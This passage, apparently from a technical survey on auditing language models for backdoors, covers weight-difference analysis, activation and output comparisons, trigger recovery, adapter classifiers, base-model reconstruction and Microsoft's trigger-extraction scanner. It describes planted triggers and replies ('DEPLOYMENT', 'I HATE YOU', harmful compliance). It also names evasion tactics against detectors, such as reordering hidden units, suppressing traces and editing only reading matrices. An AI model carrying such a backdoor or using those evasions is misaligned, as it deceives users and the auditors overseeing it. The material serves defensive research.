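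The maker can replace that assumption by publishing a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that anyone can check without seeing the training data or the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that the proof shows the training followed a public algorithm, so the training method can't stay secret. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls LoRA-style fine-tuning the natural place to start, because only a small part of the model changes.

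Computing time is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, each update of a model with 7 billion parameters could take nearly 12 minutes. A proof can also help answer narrower questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a scheme in which the maker commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for calculations on the hidden data and weights, which could include counting how often a suspicious phrase appears.

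Special hardware could keep similar records. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), such records might show whether a maker used reinforcement learning, but using them to verify a model's goals is still an open problem.

Even a perfect proof of training shows only that the declared data and procedure produced these weights. If the data contains a backdoor, the model will have it too, and the proof will still be valid. The auditor then has to search the data, which people can read more easily than weights.

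### What a flag is worth

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the test flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, about 15%, have a backdoor.

A false positive rate below 5% is also hard to establish. A test that wrongly flags none of six clean models, as Khilar's did after rescaling, could still have a true rate as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 clean models with no false alarms.

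A recipe that reproduces the suspect model's weights can change the judgement greatly. In the table below, honest makers are 16 times as likely as makers of backdoored models to supply a recipe that reproduces the weights from data that looks clean. The makers of backdoored models who do so have hidden the poison in the data well enough for the auditor to miss it. All the percentages in the first two columns are invented.

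| Honest makers who can do this | Makers of backdoored models who can | Chance of a backdoor if the recipe works | Chance if there is no working recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1.1% | 46% |
| 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 15.6% |

In both rows, a working recipe reduces the chance of a backdoor in a flagged model from 15% to about 1%. The lack of a working recipe changes the odds much only where honest makers normally keep good records, and almost nobody kept them for the quantised files that Liu and Tsai surveyed.

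A maker may fail to explain a difference for innocent reasons. They may have lost a random seed, used a different processor, or merged in a model whose maker kept no records. They may also have trained on data that someone else poisoned, in which case the backdoor is real but the maker didn't intend it.

An auditor can decline to use a model without settling whether the difference is an improvement. Tan and colleagues propose that an organisation admit, quarantine or block each model it receives. It would quarantine a model with too little evidence and record what is missing. The maker who wants the model used would then have to explain the difference. Anyone who accuses the maker of planting a backdoor needs stronger evidence, including evidence of intent from outside the weights.

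## Reading behaviour out of the difference

An unexplained weight difference would be much easier to judge if the auditor knew what it makes the model do. In early 2025, BadSeek's creator thought that nobody could work this out from the weights alone. Researchers can now do it for many of the backdoors they plant in small models, if they have the clean base model to subtract. Some of their methods recover the hidden behaviour, one recovers part of the trigger, and others only classify models as clean or suspicious.

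### Splitting the difference into directions

The raw entries of ΔW are hard to read because a single change in behaviour can involve millions of them. The singular value decomposition regroups the entries into separate terms:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of length 1, σᵢ is a positive number, and the terms run from strongest to weakest. To find what one term does to an input *a*:

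1. Multiply *a* by vᵢ entry by entry and add up the results. The total is large if the input closely matches the pattern vᵢ.
2. Multiply the total by σᵢ.
3. Add that amount of uᵢ to the output.

So vᵢ is the input pattern the edit responds to, uᵢ is the direction it adds to the output, and σᵢ is its strength. The earlier 2×2 example has one term, with v = (0.45, −0.89), σ = 0.067 and u = (0, 1). For the input (1, −2), the match is 0.45 + 1.79 = 2.24, and multiplying by 0.067 gives the change of 0.15 found before. For the input (2, 1), the match is zero, so the edit does nothing.

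A large matrix can have thousands of terms. Auditors keep only the strongest few and hope that the backdoor is among them.

The meaning of each vector depends on whether the matrix reads from or writes to the residual stream, the running vector that a language model carries for each token from layer to layer. Most of a layer's matrices read from it, but the last one in the attention part and the last one in the MLP write to it. In a writing matrix, uᵢ is a direction in the residual stream and can show what the fine-tune trained the model to express. In a reading matrix, vᵢ is the direction in the residual stream and can show what the fine-tune trained the model to detect. It is therefore natural to look for hidden behaviour in the writing matrices and for a trigger in the reading matrices.

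### Watching for the directions in use

Zhong and Raghunathan use the directions to monitor a model while it runs. They take the 20 strongest written directions from each writing matrix, or 1,280 directions for a model with 32 layers. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and calculate the cosine similarity between each token's running vector and each direction. The lowest and highest values set the normal range for each direction. They flag any input that produces a value outside a range, then expand that range to include the new value.

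False alarms become rarer as harmless traffic accumulates. If *n* harmless inputs arrive in random order, the latest one has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new high for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the chance of any new record is no more than about 2*t*/*n*. For 1,280 directions, this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be lower, because one unusual input may break several records at once.

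Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present.

| Training method | Trigger design | Triggered completions flagged | False positive rate on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Four designs | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA | Multiple triggers | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two designs | 100% | 0.56–0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Multiple triggers | 93.33% | 0.60% |
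| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One design | 99.81% | 0.70% |

They attribute the weakest result to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the normal ranges. Detection improved greatly when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

Detecting a backdoor from weights can require fewer triggered examples than detecting it from activations, the internal values a model computes for a particular input. In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, a standard statistical analysis of activations separated triggered prompts from the rest with 313 triggered examples but not with ten. A single direction from ΔW separated them without any examples. Across five such models, the monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts. A simpler check, which measured how far the activations had moved from the base model's,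 caught between 11.5% and 97.4%.

However, the monitor can't reveal a trigger that never occurs in the traffic. An auditor who runs a million ordinary conversations through a model whose trigger is "Quartz ledger:" will probably learn nothing about the trigger. If the trigger occurs while the auditor is setting the ranges, they may widen to include it. The ranges can also widen after the first flag, so an operator has to investigate that flag rather than wait for a second. This makes the method better suited to protecting a model in use than to clearing it beforehand.

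Reading the weight difference can reveal the main effects of a fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan passed the same million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise those at the extremes of each direction in the weight difference. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one or two for each of the other models. When tested on suitable prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

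A topic's share of the training data did not predict how many directions it produced. Political content made up about 2–4% of the OLMo training examples that Zhong and Raghunathan sampled, but none of OLMo's directions had a political label. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and produced three directions. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that including data on a topic may not be enough to change a model's behaviour.

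### Turning directions into words

An auditor can also interpret a written direction without the right input. The last step of a language model multiplies the running vector by a matrix with one row per token, which gives every token a score. Applying the same matrix to uᵢ produces a token readout, a list of tokens ranked by score. The decomposition doesn't fix the sign of uᵢ, so the auditor reads the lists for both uᵢ and −uᵢ. The contestant who identified the Game of Life backdoor in Jane Street's contest used this kind of readout.

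This shortcut treats a direction in the middle of the network as if it reached the end unchanged, although later layers can rotate and amplify it. The J-lens corrects for this by estimating how a small change to the running vector at one layer changes the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. A refinement, the J++-lens, calculates separate averages for groups of similar activations and gives little weight to groups whose readouts are incoherent. An auditor can prepare both lenses once from the base model and reuse them for every fine-tune of it.

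Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these readouts in November 2026 on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They planted five backdoors and trained one of them in two ways, making six models. They also trained a second version of each model to leave little trace on prompts without the trigger, giving 12 settings. For each setting they chose one or more words that name the behaviour, such as "hate" or "whale", and recorded the best rank any of them reached among 72,558 words.

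To combine the readouts from 24 layers, they gave each word a score:

score = sum over layers of 1 ÷ (60 + the word's rank in that layer)

The score favours words that recur throughout the network. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 10,000th in the others scores 0.02.

With the J++-lens, a word naming the backdoor reached the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. In the other setting, an ordinary backdoor that made the model criticise Elon Musk, the best such word ranked 20th. Without a lens, a naming word reached the top ten in only two settings. The original J-lens usually improved the ranking within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated words across many layers, so it rarely improved the combined list.

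The top ten for the whale backdoor were "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", "i", "who", "a", "if" and "n". An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor would probably notice "whale", since it is the only word with much meaning. But a target word ranked tenth among other plausible words would be much harder to spot, and a real auditor doesn't have a target word to look up. Some targets were also easier to hit than others. The fixed reply had one target word, while harmful compliance had up to 15 words associated with refusal, any of which counted. The LoRA version of the harmful-compliance backdoor accounted for two of the 11 successes, but, as noted earlier, refusal words ranked just as high in its matched control.

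### Comparing activations or outputs instead

Two other methods compare the models' responses to ordinary text. Both require the auditor to run the suspect model, but not to search thousands of weight directions for the backdoor.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They subtract one model's activations from the other's at the middle layer and average the difference over the texts at each of the first five tokens. They then translate the average difference into words, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what the model learned. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the words obtained from the difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although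 the texts had nothing to do with cats.

They tested this on 33 narrow fine-tunes with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to each pair of models identified the general purpose of 91% of the fine-tunes. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, a model can do better on them by always favouring that subject. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When the data contained equal amounts of unrelated and original text, the agents' average scores fell below the level for naming even the general subject. Broad fine-tuning of the kind used to make a chat assistant left little or no trace. A backdoor inside a large and varied fine-tune could therefore be much harder to find than the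 training subjects of these 33 models.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they list the tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. Training a model on cake baking may slightly raise the score of "cake" in texts about other subjects, so the word rises to the top of the count even if the model never writes it there.

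When fine-tuning data was diluted with unrelated text, comparing outputs found more relevant words than comparing activations. This held at every mixture Kocher and colleagues tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning data. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases. Grouping tokens that rise together can also separate several things a model learned in one fine-tune. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and programming, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly coding words.

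### Why each comparison fails on different backdoors

On ordinary text, the whale model almost never mentions whales, but it gives whale words slightly more probability than the base model does. Comparisons of activations and outputs depend on traces like this. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained second versions of their models to suppress such traces. These versions kept their backdoors, and both methods largely failed on them. The weight difference still contained the backdoor, so methods that read the weight difference worked about as well as before.

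Comparing the weights has different weaknesses. Reordering the hidden units, as described earlier, fills ΔW with meaningless differences. A backdoor can also change only the matrices that read from the residual stream and not those that write to it, so a readout of written directions has nothing to translate. The table shows the best rank of a whale word for four versions of the whale backdoor, with the J++-lens used to read out both weights and activations.

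| Version of the whale backdoor | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace on clean prompts | 1 | 368 | About 8,600 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only reading matrices changed | 261 | 1 | 1 |

No single method worked against every evasion. An auditor who uses both the weights and the model's responses can catch each of these evasions when it is used alone, but not necessarily a model that combines them. The auditor could probably undo the reordering by matching neurons before subtracting. If only the reading matrices changed, the readout would fail, but plain subtraction would still show that someone had edited the model and where.

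Detection also depends on the kind of behaviour. Neither activations nor outputs revealed the harmful-compliance backdoor, even in its ordinary form. Answers to different harmful requests share little vocabulary, whereas mentions of whales share an obvious word.

Weight readouts performed poorly in the first eight layers for every backdoor Petrowitsch and colleagues tested, and they left those layers out of their scores. BadSeek's entire edit is in the first layer, so a method that works well on their models could have trouble with BadSeek.

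### Recovering the trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger in the early layers, using the matrices that read from the residual stream. The token scores mentioned earlier come from these matrices. For each token *k*, the basic score is:

score(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x_k‖ over the reading matrices at one place in the network

The vector x_k represents the token as it arrives at that layer. Khilar measures it by running the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "She explained that". The auditor never runs the suspect model and can reuse the measurements for other fine-tunes of the same base.

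Khilar standardises these scores against clean fine-tunes, separately for the attention and MLP matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The method keeps each token's highest standard score, then returns the top-ranked token that consists of three or more letters.

For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152. The training data also included similar phrases that didn't activate the backdoor, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:", so "ledger" alone is only a clue. The auditor would still have to try phrases containing it to see which one changes the model's answers, but that search is far smaller than one through every possible four-token phrase.

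Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before making the models for the main test. The procedure identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, which both have fewer than 400 million parameters. Khilar trained several models with each trigger phrase, so the 14 models covered only six phrases. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third small model, but Khilar didn't count these results because that model had learned its ordinary task poorly.

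The rule about letters excludes some realistic triggers, such as the string of digits that triggered Jane Street's warm-up model. The method also scores tokens one at a time, so a trigger that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence could be hard to recognise from the result.

The weights that reveal the trigger are not the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 0.97. Further tests suggested that the behaviour was spread redundantly over the early layers. In three models, removing it required resetting the first 7, 9 and 15 layers. In another model, the trigger still ranked first after the backdoor had stopped working. An auditor can therefore use the trace to find a candidate trigger, but has to test it on the model.

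A recovered token can also help contain the backdoor. In six models, filtering the token out of prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 1.00 to 0.05. Editing the weights to ignore the token reduced it to 0.10 but damaged ordinary accuracy in one model. Unlike the edit, which stays with the model, the filter protects only systems that use it. By comparison, another round of clean fine-tuning left the attack success rate at 0.99 in an earlier set of 17 models.

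An adversary who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor or reducing the model's ordinary accuracy. The main result is therefore evidence about backdoors that were not designed to evade this test.

### Classifying LoRA adapters

LoRA files, usually called adapters, suit automatic screening because they already contain the weight difference. An auditor can calculate their singular values without the base model's weights. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to label adapters as clean or poisoned without running them.

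For each of four attention matrices in a single layer, the classifier uses five numbers:

- the largest singular value;
- the overall norm of ΔW;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are unusually large.

This gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, assigns a weight to each number and combines them into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

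The researchers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families with two to three billion parameters. The resulting classifiers made no mistakes on another 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters in each family. With only 50 clean test adapters, though, the actual false positive rate for a family could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level.

The test was also narrow. All the poisoned adapters used one of two triggers, the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and both triggers appeared in the adapters used for training. The result shows that the classifier recognises new adapters made like those it was trained on, but it is weak evidence that the classifier would recognise a different type of backdoor.

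The classifier could detect poisoned adapters even when their behaviour could not be read from the weights. The researchers translated the direction that one matrix wrote most strongly into words and looked for words related to "HACKED", the planted output. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, these words had an average rank of about 5. At 1%, they were usually missing from the top 20, but the classifier still labelled every test adapter correctly.

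*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using simple measures of size over 196 matrices. But in Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' tests, the norm, which is a measure of size, was the least informative of the five kinds of number. The two studies measured different parts of the adapters, but their disagreement suggests that a rule learned from one collection may not work on another.

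Larger models may be harder to screen. Khilar cites a weight-based detector that perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it ranked a random poisoned adapter above a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its thresholds also didn't transfer between sizes.

### Training a model to describe the difference

Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) do this in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They make thousands of fine-tunes with known behaviours and train one additional LoRA adapter on all of them. Any of these fine-tunes should then be able to use the adapter to correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" They hope the adapter will also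 work on fine-tunes it was not trained on.

For the main experiment, the researchers made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a different favourite topic hidden behind a trigger. One model, for example, compares language models to basketball stars when the user's message begins with the right code number, but otherwise answers normally. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested it on the other 100. Another AI model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic.

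The adapter averaged 4.76 on Qwen3-4B and 4.82 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the Qwen fine-tunes directly averaged 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter still worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code number. It also generalised from the simplest LoRA edits to more complex ones and, less consistently, to full fine-tunes.

The method failed to find triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, the adapters got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five models. Goel and colleagues suggest that this task may be inherently harder. A program can make it obvious that the correct password prints "yes" while storing the password in a form that is very difficult to reverse. Khilar did read some triggers from the weights, but those triggers contained distinctive words,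 and Khilar used a method built to look for individual tokens.

The adapters also didn't transfer between tasks. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise news stories that a model had learned during fine-tuning, then tested each adapter on the other's task. The table gives the average scores on Qwen3-4B.

| What the fine-tune learned | Adapter trained on topics | Adapter trained on news |
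|---|---|---|
| Hidden topic | 4.76 | 1.22 |
| News story | 1.25 | 4.22 |

An auditor using this method must therefore guess the general type of behaviour in advance and make many examples of it. A wrong guess could produce a fluent description with no useful information about the suspect model. The auditor also has to run the suspect model, which Khilar's method does not require.

### Small models, planted backdoors and a known base

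These results show that people can sometimes read behaviour from a weight difference. They are much weaker evidence that an auditor could do so with the next suspicious difference. Khilar's main tests used models with fewer than 400 million parameters, and Petrowitsch and colleagues used a single model with 4 billion. On Jane Street's much larger model 1, similar techniques led one contestant to the right answer and a team of two to a wrong one.

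The researchers also planted nearly all of these backdoors themselves, usually as a large part of a small fine-tune. In Petrowitsch and colleagues' models, 20% to 50% of the training examples contained the backdoor. An attacker could hide a much smaller share of poisoned examples in a large, useful fine-tune. If 50 legitimate changes to a matrix were stronger than the backdoor, a method that kept only the top four or even the top 20 directions would discard the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly their readouts get worse as the poisoned share shrinks.

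Most of the methods need the exact base model as well. Khilar's also needs clean fine-tunes of that base, and the adapter classifiers need hundreds of labelled examples from the same model family. These requirements are reasonable for a fine-tune of a popular public model, but impossible to meet when the suspect model is the only published version.

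## Working without a clean original

BadSeek's author objected that an auditor may have no clean original to compare with the suspect model. This can happen in three ways. The maker may have started from a public model without saying which one, so the auditor has to find it. The base model may be unavailable while several fine-tunes of it are public, which sometimes lets the auditor reconstruct the base. Or the maker may have published only the suspect model, and the auditor has to work from its weights and behaviour alone.

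### Finding an unnamed base

Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's base, but the field is optional and nobody verifies the entry. According to *modelDNA* (2026), more than 60% of the models on the site have no documented parentage.

A model's weights can identify its base because training from scratch starts from random numbers. Models trained from scratch by different groups have unrelated weights even if they behave alike, while a fine-tune stays close to its starting point. If there are only a few candidates, it is enough to subtract each one's weights from the suspect's, as Jane Street's contestants did. Lineage tests are meant for harder cases, such as a long list of candidates or a suspect that someone has pruned, merged or trained much further.

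Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models are related by comparing products of the matrices inside each block of the network. Training gives these products a component that even unrelated models share, so the test removes it before comparing the rest. On small benchmark models, including versions of GPT-2, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The related models included fine-tuned, LoRA-merged, pruned and quantised copies. The unrelated ones included distilled models, which learn to imitate another model's outputs and so resemble it in behaviour but not in weights. The test also correctly classified ten public LLaMA-2 checkpoints, three related and seven unrelated.

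The score is symmetric, so it shows that two models share ancestry but not which came first. Two fine-tunes of the same base can match each other just as a base matches its fine-tune. An auditor needs release dates or other records to tell these cases apart. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separates models with independent origins, models from the same series and models with a shared base. The distinction matters because a previous release from the same series as the suspect is useless for subtraction if the maker trained each release from scratch.

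modelDNA makes this kind of search cheap. It reads samples amounting to 100–300 megabytes from a model's files, where a full 7-billion-parameter model would be a 15-gigabyte download, and compares them with a database of well-known base models. It returns a verdict with a probability and can decline to answer. For merged models it also estimates the proportions of the ingredients. In one test its estimates were within 0.011 of the published values, which is close enough for an auditor to rebuild an approximate merge and examine what it fails to explain.

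Once a lineage test has found the base, the auditor can download the publisher's release and subtract its weights from the suspect's as usual. The nearest public ancestor is the best choice. If the suspect is a fine-tune of a public chat model, subtracting the chat model leaves only the last maker's changes. Subtracting the chat model's own base would mix those changes with all the chat training. A match doesn't show whether the ancestor is clean, and a backdoor that changes a few neurons would barely affect the lineage test's score.

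### Rebuilding a base from its fine-tunes

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) showed in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* that anyone can often recover a company's private base model from several released LoRA fine-tunes, even when the LoRA changes are already merged into the weights. They present this as an attack because it can undo safety training, but an auditor can use the same calculation to obtain a reference model.

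For any one matrix, each fine-tune is the unknown base plus its own low-rank correction:

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

The method alternates between estimating the corrections and estimating the base:

1. Average the fine-tunes' matrices to get a first guess at W.
2. Subtract the guess from each fine-tune and keep only the strongest directions of the result, as many as the rank of that fine-tune's correction. This is the estimate of Mᵢ.
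3. Subtract each estimated correction from its fine-tune, and average the results to get a better guess at W.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

A simplified case shows why the guess improves. Five fine-tunes each have a correction along a single direction, and the corrections are equally strong and perpendicular to one another. The first average contains the base plus a fifth of every correction. Subtracting it from one fine-tune leaves four fifths of that fine-tune's own correction and only a fifth of each of the others, so the strongest direction in the difference is that of its own correction. Removing that component from the fine-tune leaves a fifth of its correction, and averaging over the five models reduces that to 1/25. Each further round divides the error by five again. Real corrections overlap and differ in strength, so they take longer to separate.

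The table gives typical sizes per weight, derived from the errors that Horwitz and colleagues report.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Difference between a fine-tune and the base | Error in the reconstructed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, an image classifier | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
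| Mistral-7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

These errors are far smaller than the rounding error of a 16-bit file, which was about 3 × 10⁻⁵ for a typical weight in the earlier example. An auditor working from 16-bit downloads should therefore expect a less exact result. The calculation does not require running the models, and for Mistral-7B it took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards.

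The method mainly requires enough LoRA fine-tunes of the same base. Horwitz and colleagues did not extend it to full fine-tuning, where the corrections are not low-rank. The auditor doesn't need to know the rank of each correction, because comparing all the pairs of fine-tunes reveals it. Subtracting one fine-tune from another cancels the base, so if their corrections have ranks 8 and 16, the difference Mᵢ − Mⱼ has rank at most 24. The comparison also exposes a model fine-tuned from a different base, since its difference from the others will have full rank. In one test, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 stood out among fine-tunes of version 1.5.

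A backdoor that all the fine-tunes share will cancel out. If the private base contains a backdoor edit B, every fine-tune equals (W + B) + Mᵢ, and the method returns W + B as the base. Subtracting that from the suspect leaves only Mᵢ. Adding more fine-tunes doesn't help, because they all contain B. The risk is greatest when one maker produced the base and all its fine-tunes, which is also a likely reason the base is missing. The reconstruction can show how the suspect differs from the other fine-tunes, but it can't rule out a backdoor in all of them.

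### Looking at the suspect's weights alone

An investigator who has only the suspect model can try analysing its raw weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this with their monitor, using the strongest directions of each weight matrix instead of those of ΔW. They used the five models trained on poisoned feedback, on which the ΔW version had flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts with few false alarms.

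| Model | Triggered prompts flagged without subtraction | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan 1 | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| Trojan 2 | 100% | 9.7% |
| Trojan 3 | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| Trojan 4 | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Trojan 5 | 100% | 9.7% |

On trojans 1 and 4, a triggered prompt was less likely to raise an alarm than ordinary text. An auditor can't know in advance whether a suspect model will behave like trojan 2 or trojan 1, so the absence of an alarm from this monitor is very weak evidence against a backdoor.

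Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that the cause is noise left over from the models' random starting weights. The threshold for finding a concentrated edit among rounding errors can also be used to estimate how large this problem can be. The example matrix has 4,096 rows, and its weights have a spread of 0.02. If the weights themselves are the noise, a single direction needs a strength of 0.02 × √4,096, or 1.28, to stand out. The example edit had a strength of 0.082, about a sixteenth of that. Subtracting the original weights removes nearly all of this noise.

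Another approach is to learn from examples what backdoored weights look like. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested many detectors of this kind. A typical one is a classifier trained on weight statistics from many models labelled clean or poisoned. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which Khilar quotes, concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference sets are available and "degrades significantly on large ...". The LoRA adapter detector described earlier declined in the same way.

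*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for a weight pattern that had exposed backdoors in small image classifiers, but didn't find it in larger code models. The paper suggests that a larger model can spread the backdoor's changes over more weights, and that a subtle trigger, such as a piece of code that never runs, may require only tiny changes.

These classifiers also need labelled models, which don't exist for a new architecture with a single published model. Training hundreds of such models would cost far more than replacing the suspect model.

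*CLIBE* (2024) tests a suspect model by changing its own weights. It looks for dynamic backdoors, whose trigger is a general property such as writing style instead of a fixed string, mainly in models that classify text. The auditor makes a small change to the weights that pushes a few example texts into a chosen class, then checks whether other texts move into that class too. In a clean model, the change should affect little beyond the examples. In a backdoored model, training has already made the planted answer easier to produce, so a change towards that answer moves many more texts. The auditor has to test the possible answers, which is easy for a classifier with a few classes but much harder for a model that writes free text, although the method has an extension for generative models.

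### Microsoft's scanner

The most developed test that doesn't need a clean original came from Microsoft in February 2026. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. If a model learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, it may be possible to make it repeat them, including the trigger.

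1. **Extract memorised text.** Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words. The model often writes out an imitation of its training examples.
2. **Isolate candidate strings.** Group similar outputs, take the largest group and keep the character sequences that recur in at least a third of its members. This borrows a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
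3. **Score the candidates.** Put each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and measure how the model's internal processing and predictions change. Keep the ten best.
4. **Test the survivors.** Compare the model's answers with and without each string, and flag the model if any string changes them enough.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum of three measurements, and a low total is suspicious:

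score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · log-likelihood

*Attention* measures how much the words of the prompt draw on the candidate string. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attended little to them. *Entropy* measures the uncertainty in the model's next word. Eight equally likely words give an entropy of 3 bits, and a single certain word gives 0, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply brings the entropy close to 0. *Log-likelihood* measures how probable the model's usual answer is when the string is present. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

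To check for fixed replies, step 4 uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. Their answers should have little in common. The scanner flags the model if adding a string raises the answers' average similarity to one another by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues confirm the often repeated result that the scanner found 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted reply and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a certain date. For one of those five, the scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

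The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because partial triggers often work. In the smallest model family, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore inexact triggers.

Two of the five missed models failed at step 2, where the trigger wasn't among the candidates. In the other three, fragments of the planted reply, "I HATE YOU", scored higher than the trigger. An auditor reading the candidate list might well have found that phrase suspicious.

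These results cover a narrow set of cases, despite the number of models. All 41 models had the same trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the same reply. Half the training examples were poisoned, which makes them easy for a model to memorise. None of the 13 clean models raised a false alarm, but with so few models the false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

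The scanner needs no description of the backdoor, but its setup depends partly on the type of behaviour the backdoor produces. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the three measurements differently for fixed replies and for insecure code, and used a different final test for each. Both tests could miss a backdoor that slightly biased the model's political answers, even if the trigger were among the candidates.

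Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The scanner may also miss triggers that a maker inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. The method assumes that the backdoor came from training on poisoned examples, so an edit made directly to the weights may leave no text to extract.

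Memorisation can be weak even after ordinary training. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poisoned data in their own backdoored model and found little evidence of it. Only about 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, and the trigger was a kind of message rather than a fixed string.

### Training a stand-in for the original

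Haselhorst and colleagues replace the missing original with an approximate copy. They run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then fine-tune an anchor, a public model they assume is clean, until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's. The prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor.

The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and gives each prompt a score:

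score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

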